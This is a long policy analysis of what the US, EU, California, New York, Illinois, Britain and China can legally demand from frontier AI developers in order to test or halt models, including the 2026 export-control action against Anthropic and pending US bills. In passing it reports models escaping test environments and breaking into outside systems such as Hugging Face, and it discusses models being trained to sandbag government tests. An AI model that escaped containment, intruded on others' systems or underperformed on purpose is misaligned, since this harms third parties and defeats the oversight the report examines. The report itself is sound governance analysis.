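The period runs back from the first release to selected partners, which can come well before the public launch. OpenAI gave partners its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026 and released them to everyone on 9 July, so a full 30-day window would have opened on 27 May, 43 days before the public launch. Internal deployment does not count as release to a partner, so a company could use a covered model in its own research for months before the window opened.

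One clause of the order lets developers ask the government whether models "under development" meet the threshold, so officials could in principle hear about a model during training. But the developer decides whether to ask, and the clause doesn't entitle officials to checkpoints. The order also makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. If the framework restricts how agencies may use what they learn, it could prevent them from relying on a test result to justify action against the developer.

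Section 3 of the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. But it does not remove agencies' existing powers, and Section 5 expressly preserves every authority the law gives them. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### A refusal and its consequences

An official told Axios that in June 2026 the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, but could not persuade the company (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and the official said the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened the defences of its national security agencies.

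On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The letter covered any export or transfer of the two models, including to Anthropic employees who were foreign citizens, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which called this use of export controls unprecedented. Violations would bring financial and civil penalties. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

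The government relaxed the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a letter of 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos 5 and recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with officials on protocols, standards and releases. Lutnick then lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. He reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to the German broadcaster DW. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nearly three weeks after losing it.

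Anthropic refused to delay a release, but it did not refuse to let the government test a model. It already had an agreement with CAISI for pre-deployment testing. The June order contains no penalty for a developer that refuses access, and the Mythos case does not establish one. The case suggests, however, that a developer that ignores an informal request may face a formal order under some other law.

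In a post quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic also announced closer collaboration with the government on pre-release testing and information sharing, and proposed giving government partners earlier access to evaluate models independently. Anthropic made these commitments while the government was blocking its best products, and the government may block them again, so its cooperation is no longer voluntary in the ordinary sense. But no law specifies what officials may inspect at Anthropic, and none of this applies to its competitors.

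Export controls would be a poor way to enforce a halt because they regulate who may receive an item. According to Mayer Brown and Anthropic, the letter did not require the company to stop training, and its American staff could keep using the models internally. So the measure cut off hospitals and software firms abroad while still allowing the internal use that matters most for loss of control.

### OpenAI's staggered release

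OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the action against Anthropic, and it was more accommodating. On 26 June it released the models to a small group of partners at the government's request (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). It objected to the arrangement as a long-term default, saying that it kept the tools from people who needed them, including cybersecurity defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staged the release at the government's request because the framework required by the June order did not yet exist.

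Accounts of the government's role differ. In its post, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

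CAISI did more testing during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. When OpenAI announced the wide release on 7 July, a source described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted". The official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that any testing is voluntary.

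This is also the clearest case of a developer releasing a model while the government was still examining it. OpenAI faced no consequences because officials had agreed to a limited release and knew who the customers were. The order would not have penalised a wider release either, but after the events of 12 June, OpenAI would have had to consider that the Commerce Department might send another letter.

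Testing of this kind still examines models only at a late stage. By the time CAISI did its additional work, OpenAI had finished the models, set their prices and given them to customers. In its post, OpenAI concentrated on cyber misuse and reported that the flagship model, Sol, found bugs and building blocks for attacks on the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. An authority worried about loss of control would also have wanted to know what Sol had been doing inside OpenAI in the preceding months.

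### A framework that outsiders cannot read

An official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework by 3 August, but did not describe its contents. The next day the administration presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government planned to share the details only with a select group of companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers objected. On 10 September CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished.

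Parts of such a document could reasonably stay secret. A developer that knew the exact cyber benchmark could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a list of the government's tests would help attackers. But neither concern applies to the basic terms, such as how long testers get, whether they may fine-tune a model, and what happens to their findings. Without those terms, legislators cannot judge whether the voluntary system is good enough to make a law unnecessary, and a small company that wants to comply cannot find out how.

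### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord he called "morally binding" with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign. The accord is formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and has no enforcement mechanism.

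Each company made four commitments, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Controls should track a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from gaining unintended access to computer systems. An internal team should monitor safety, and an external auditor should assess whether the controls work. A board committee should review the reports of both internal and external auditors.

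The accord covers more of the relevant issues than the June order because it mentions alignment and applies to a company's internal controls as well as to release. But its auditors work for the companies and report to their boards. If an auditor concluded that a company had lost track of its own agents, the government might never find out under these terms. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. It quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

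Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force or SI Force, adopted its charter in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

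The task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors may also have little to audit at first, since a company can hire one a month before it has standards to check. The Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also calls the accord nonbinding.

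Some companies already give outsiders more access than this. Anthropic, for example, lets METR staff work inside the company. The accord does not require the others to do the same.

### Is this licensing in effect?

Some observers argue that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, written just after the action against Anthropic, argues that the government will use whatever powers it has to force a model off the market if it considers the model too dangerous. The article says dangerous models may need government oversight, but criticizes this decision because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came only after the model was in use. It also suggests that the administration's long dispute with Anthropic may have played a part.

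OpenAI's experience two weeks later supports the argument. The company restricted a frontier model to a government-approved list of users, which no American developer had done before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, who first reported the plan in The Information, described growing confusion in the industry about the government's wish to review models before release. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will probably treat a request from the same department as an instruction.

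The legal texts and the White House's statements support the opposite view. Section 3 creates no licence, and companies need not apply to anyone before releasing a model. The official who denied giving OpenAI permission was wrong to say that the order bars mandatory licensing, since it only declines to authorise it. Still, no other federal rule cited in these disputes requires approval before release. Anthropic released Fable and Mythos without the government's agreement, which would have been an offence under a licensing law. On the day of the September accord, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth and praised the companies for policing themselves.

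The evidence for licensing comes mainly from June and early July, before the government had finished its framework. By autumn the administration was emphasising internal controls and private auditors. The term "licensing" therefore fits early summer better than late 2026, unless the unpublished framework includes some form of approval. The government can still, at its discretion, block the distribution of a particular model at short notice. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* calls export controls a blunt tool for this purpose.

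In June, the Commerce Department had one of the three powers that a halt requires. It could order a company to stop distributing a model, but it had no legal right to inspect the model first and no stated test for judging it. A licensing authority normally has a right to information from every applicant and a published standard for its decisions.

### The case for relying on consent

Voluntary access has the large practical advantage of already being in place. Congress has not agreed on a federal AI law, and Duball quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson calling consensus "elusive". Meanwhile, CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations. The administration produced its framework about two months after the June order and could change the terms again as quickly. A statute that specified today's testing methods might be out of date before the courts finished interpreting it.

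Cooperation also makes the tests better. Examiners who receive a model without explanation can waste days on faulty settings or misread a failure, whereas OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to help with GPT-5.6. Cooperation also let OpenAI fix ChatGPT Agent within a day of learning about the flaws. A company that feared a court case might send lawyers with its engineers, answer only what it was asked and record fewer of its doubts. CAISI and UK AISI have obtained their access without anyone having to go to court.

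Supporters can add that companies sometimes stop voluntarily. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the accord. Altman said the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model at all. If developers know their systems best and are willing to hold back, a government that antagonised them could end up knowing less.

These arguments are strong for testing that aims to improve products, but weaker when a test can lead to a halt. Companies have been candid with examiners when the findings had few consequences for them. A developer that expected a test to stop a project worth billions of dollars would have reason to withhold information with or without a law, and under a voluntary agreement it could do so legally. A law also need not end cooperation, since it could guarantee minimum access and leave engineers free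 to offer more. The worry about outdated statutes is a reason to let an agency set the technical details, as legislators usually do for fast-changing industries.

OpenAI's decision in September to halt a rollout may have been entirely responsible, but the company chose when to stop, what to stop and how much to explain. Staff could still be using the model inside the company after the rollout was halted. An authority without its own access could not tell whether the pause had removed the danger or only kept it from customers.

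### Where the agreements fall short of a halt

The American arrangements cover a narrow range of subjects. CAISI concentrates on national security, and the June order's threshold depends only on cyber capability. UK AISI has a broader scope that includes whether models might evade control, but it relies on the access companies choose to give it. The White House has also asked that US agencies test models first.

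A second problem is that every formal access window is timed relative to a release, so a model that never leaves the company never triggers one. CAISI has tested unreleased models, so companies will sometimes share them, but the published terms give it no right to a series of checkpoints. A developer that gave the government less than the full 30 days would delay detection further.

Companies are more likely to withdraw from voluntary testing, or to deliver late, when they expect a bad result. An authority is therefore most likely to lose information about dangerous models, and the tests that do take place would make the industry look safer than it is. The threat of export controls may discourage this, but a threat that officials apply case by case gives companies reason to worry about their political standing as well as their safety record.

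In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, which PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026), the arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence. A finding that a model is safe enough, or too dangerous, would be less credible if its testers answered to the officials who negotiate with the model's developer.

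Deciding whether to halt development requires six kinds of evidence. The voluntary testing agreements have produced useful material on two of them, capability and models' aims. They have produced fragments on three others and nothing on computing use.

| Evidence | What voluntary agreements have yielded | What an authority would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability at successive checkpoints | Scores for models near release, often with reduced safeguards, mainly on cyber and other security risks | A right to regular checkpoints during training |
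| Share of the developer's AI research that AI does | Some tests of models' skill at software and AI development | Company records of the work models actually do |
| Models running internally, their scale and permissions | Tests of some unreleased models | An inventory of internal models and the right to verify it |
| Incident and monitoring records | Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity, and disclosures that companies choose to make | Complete logs, and a duty on every developer to report |
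| Evidence about the model's aims | UK AISI's alignment tests on models that companies supply | Assured access to weights, internal activity and training data |
| Full account of computing use | No provision in the published terms | The whole account, with outside checks |

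## What laws in force let governments demand

The European Union gained a legal right to examine frontier models on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models took effect. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, obtain a model for evaluation and require a provider to reduce the model's risks. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Before August, the EU depended on developers offering access. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* mentions Anthropic's offer to show its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

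### Documents, evaluation and withdrawal

Officials would normally begin with *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, which lets them request the technical documentation that every provider must keep and anything else they need to judge whether the provider is complying. For models with systemic risk, that includes records of evaluations and serious incidents. Each request includes a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 gives officials no right to question engineers, so they would have to work from written replies.

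*Article 92*, in the same European Commission edition, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office may do this when a provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Officials need not suspect a breach to investigate a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats access to the model, including its source code, as the most significant part of this power.

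The Act left the depth of access vague, and the European Commission settled it in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). A request may cover the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and examiners may inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. Access can extend to every level that the provider's own employees have, which comes close to the parity rule that Apollo Research has asked for. The Commission can also make a provider stop logging what examiners do, which helps keep the test questions secret.

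Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for mitigation measures if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It may also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores a request can be fined. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before formal proceedings open, including keeping a model off the market. For such measures, there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act.

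Article 93 does not mention training. A provider could comply with a withdrawal request by taking a model off sale in Europe while continuing to train it or using it to build a successor. The Commission could argue that the broad phrase "mitigation measures" covers a pause in training. The provider would reply that lawmakers listed the most drastic measures separately, and that all of those concern the model's availability on the market.

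### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

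The AI Office then took up the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face and Claude models broke into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This supports the case for compulsion, because voluntary cooperation had not given the regulator what it thought it needed.

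By early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, the Commission was still working from documents and had not demanded either company's model. It was investigating past conduct with powers it had only just acquired, so a future inquiry into a dangerous model might move faster. But it would have to be much faster to match the earlier example, in which regular checkpoint tests could lead to a decision within 31 days.

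Staffing also limits the pace. The unit that would evaluate models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, Agence Europe counted 40 people working on AI safety, out of 140 in the whole office. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports them (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Its members have other jobs, mostly in universities, so they could not easily follow a training run from week to week.

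### Does the AI Act reach an unreleased model?

Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", but the Act's definition of such a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The definition of a provider is similarly limited to whoever develops a model and places it on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before market placement from the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions. Read literally, these provisions do not let the AI Office demand access to a checkpoint from a new training run.

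The Commission takes a wider view. It told the journalist Joana Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Other parts of the Act support this. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this before training ends. Article 55 requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. An interim measure that keeps a model off the market would also make little sense if the Commission could act only after the model's release.

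Both readings can be partly right, because a duty that covers the whole life of a model may still become enforceable only when the model goes on sale. The Commission could then demand the training records afterwards, when they would no longer help it stop the run. How far its powers reach before that point probably depends on the kind of model:

- A new version built on a base model already sold in Europe is the easiest for the Commission to reach. Its 2025 guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life.
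- A model from a fresh pre-training run that the company intends to sell in Europe is disputed territory. The notification duty favours the Commission, and the definition favours the company.
- A model that the company keeps for its own research is the hardest to reach. A recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) suggests that purely internal use does not count as market placement if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The Commission might reply that a model which writes most of a product's code is essential to the product, but no court has ruled on that.

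Specialists disagree along the same lines. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying its powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing. Even he, though, described the last step as restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

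The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could settle part of the dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents them as raising the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, while legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. The Commission has already acted on its wider reading once, when it found that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May in which models left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. If the model involved in such an incident was already on sale, the exclusion for work before market placement would help the company little, so a ruling on those facts would leave the status of a wholly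 new model open.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice makes the Act's general duties more specific, and providers may sign it to show how they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The Code's safety chapter lists loss of control among the systemic risks that signatories must assess. Signatories agree to run lighter evaluations at chosen points during a model's life, such as after a set amount of training computation, and fuller ones before release. They also agree to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

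Signatories to the Code promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment comes closer to a halt than anything in Article 93 and could require a stop during training, but the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote. The AI Office can challenge a company that ignored its own framework, but it would struggle to challenge one that faithfully applied a lenient framework. It would also usually see the report on a model only around the time of release.

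The Code does not require signatories to send the AI Office the results of their mid-training evaluations as they come in. If the Commission's broad reading of the Act prevails, the Commission could request those results under Article 91. They would be the closest thing to a series of checkpoint scores that it could obtain under European law.

### California and its followers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or has begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it covers a company before the model goes on sale. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework and publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model.

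Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. No other state addressed internal use earlier, and the office would at least learn from a summary that a company considered its internal models worth assessing. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no right to the underlying tests, the logs or the model. A model could also change a great deal between quarterly summaries.

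California's duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer counts if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody might meet neither condition, although the incident would matter to an authority considering a halt. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, that California needs to ensure that government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also list AI that fully automates AI research as a problem the state has yet to address.

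Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk or a developer's failure to follow its published framework. In an investigation, the attorney general could use ordinary subpoenas to get documents, but would normally need some reason to suspect a violation first. The law does not give anyone the power to order a developer to stop training or using a model.

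New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and set up an office in the state's financial regulator to receive reports and write further rules. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban, which was the provision closest to requiring a halt.

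Illinois goes further than California on verification by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors. An audit can reveal that a company publishes one safety procedure and follows another, but it does not give the government access to the model. The auditor works under contract with the developer, mainly checks whether the developer follows its own framework, and has no duty to decide whether a model is too dangerous to keep developing. A state official who reads the result learns the auditor's conclusions but cannot run further tests.

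AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a fair defence of these laws for their sponsors' purpose. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy, and say it should not be the final policy itself. But an authority deciding whether to halt development would still depend on evidence that the developer selected.

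### Britain's missing statute

The UK has not given its AI Security Institute statutory powers, so a developer can refuse it a model at any stage without penalty. The government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such an Act. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers demand information about certain deals involving AI companies and block those deals. It applies to changes of ownership or control, so training a more dangerous model does not trigger it.

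The EU's AI Office has a right to access models, but its evaluation team is new and has less experience testing for loss of control than Britain's institute, which has no such right.

### Filing before launch in China

China has required a form of approval before public release since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company submits its own assessment through the CAC's provincial office, and officials test the service before allowing it to launch.

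The tests mostly cover content. Under the national standard for these assessments, a developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also samples at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% must pass. The 31 listed risks include subversion of state power, discrimination, commercial violations and unreliable answers. A model could pass everything in the standard and still be skilled at evading its developer's control.

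The CAC can demand more than the filing. Article 19 of the measures requires providers to cooperate with inspectors, explain the sources, scale and types of their training data and how their algorithms work, and provide necessary technical and data support. The CAC can order corrections and suspend a service if the provider refuses. California's officials have no comparable right to information about training.

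But the measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that is still in training or used only internally. Chinese officials can also seek cooperation under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, but that law sets out no procedure for testing a model and no standard for stopping its development.

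### The American reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

For about a year, the United States had a rule that covered models during training. President Biden's executive order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

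Companies had to report their training plans and activities, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Until official testing guidance was ready, those tests included tests of a model's ability to replicate itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power, which no law described above requires.

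The order entitled the government to reports, but did not let it test a model or stop a training run. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Revoking Biden's order did not change the statute behind it. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require reports, inspect premises and records and take sworn testimony to assess the country's industrial base. Biden's order used only some of these powers. Critics of the order doubted that a law about industrial mobilisation could support routine supervision of software. The fine for wilful refusal is at most $10,000, which is small for a frontier developer, though the penalty can include a year in prison. Congress has to renew the power periodically, so a halt regime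 built on it could lapse. A new president could also end the regime, as happened with the reporting duty.

### What remains out of reach

The table shows what each law gives an authority for each of the six kinds of evidence needed for a halt. Britain is absent because it has no such law.

| Evidence | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York and Illinois | China's filing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
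| Capability at successive checkpoints | Direct tests of models on the market; access during training disputed | Published results at release | Published results at release | Tests before public launch, mainly of content |
| Share of the developer's AI research that AI does | Company records, if needed to judge compliance | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Models running internally, their scale and permissions | Records on request; reach over unreleased models disputed | Summaries of the company's own risk assessments | Disclosure on California's pattern, with no right to inspect | Outside the rules |
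| Incident and monitoring records | Reports of serious incidents, with further records on request | Reports of narrowly defined incidents | Incident reports, within 72 hours in New York | Cooperation with inspections of public services |
| Evidence about the model's aims | Weights and internals of models within the Act's scope | No access | No government access; audits in Illinois check procedures | Explanations of training data and algorithms |
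| Full account of computing use | Computation used for a given model, not for the whole company | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The most serious gap for governments deciding whether to halt development is that they have no undisputed right to examine a model while a company is training it or using it only internally. California's law covers developers at that stage but gives officials no access. Officials get deep access under the EU's law, but it may not apply until the model reaches the market.

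The lack of a power to stop training is also serious, but a government in a hurry can sometimes find a legal way to act, as the Commerce Department did with its export-control letter in June 2026. A government cannot produce months of checkpoint results on short notice, or order a company to switch off an internal model it doesn't know exists.

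## What pending US bills would compel

As of 5 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the several bills before it that would require developers to give examiners access to unreleased models. Any bill that has not become law lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. For now, the bills are most useful as a set of options for anyone drafting a power to compel access.

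Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) wrote the forerunner, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part, supply code, training data and weights on request, and keep a system off the market until they complied. The bill counts loss-of-control scenarios and scheming (covertly pursuing unintended aims) as adverse incidents. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

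| Proposal | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who examines | What the developer must open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, released 2 December | Government evaluators inside companies | Models, before internal or external deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models, before a required approval for release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Put forward in the House without its original Republican co-lead | Independent verification organisations | Risk management and frontier models |
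| Warner's July bill, S. 5061 | Introduced in the Senate | National Security Agency (NSA) | Weights and operating software, 21 days before release |
| Warner's later bill | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September | Government | Models, 45 days before release |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced 18 September | NSA | Full access to models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Digital and physical infrastructure |
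| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938 | Introduced in September 2025 | Department of Energy | Code, training data and weights, on request |
| Anthropic's draft | Shown to lawmakers; the company plans to revise it | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The company and its frontier models, periodically |

### The SAFE AI Act

Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November. They released the discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Sponsors use such drafts to collect comments before introducing a bill, so the wording may still change.

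In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rank the SAFE AI Act above the two other serious frontier AI bills now under consideration, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they would test models before both internal and external deployment.

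The bill would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt a model. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes this as targeted authority for cases of "serious and immediate danger". The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, giving them a financial reason to find problems before an evaluator did.

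Its most unusual provision would let CAISI make companies specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read the two powers together as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on growth would make detection delay less dangerous, because a model would not go as far past a threshold while the authority was deciding. If the limit lengthened the doubling time from 120 days to 240, growth during the 137-day delay of a late testing window would fall from 2.2-fold to about 1.5-fold. The limit would also be based on the rate of progress, which can be estimated from METR's data more reliably than the level reached.

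Enforcement would be harder. A company could evade a limit on test performance by training its model to do poorly on whatever test CAISI used, and a limit on inputs such as computing power would miss gains from better methods. CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit, along with evaluators who could see what the company was really doing.

The bill's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Some delay is hard to avoid, since the department would have to write standards and hire people able to judge frontier models. But reading logs and testing checkpoints takes far less preparation than writing a defensible safety standard, so the duty to give access could start much earlier than the rest.

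### When access begins

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would require a provider to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. The bill Warner pursued in September would have lengthened this period to 45 days. Because access is tied to release, the NSA would test something close to what customers would get, and developers would not have to host inspectors while they were still experimenting. A release date is also easy to prove.

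The earlier hypothetical case shows what these dates would mean. The model crosses the danger threshold on day 0, training ends on day 60, and the company plans to release the model on day 150. The authority again takes seven days to decide after receiving test results.

| Access begins | Authority first sees the model | Decision if tests take 10 days | Decision if tests take 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
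| 21 days before release | Day 129 | Day 146 | Day 164 |
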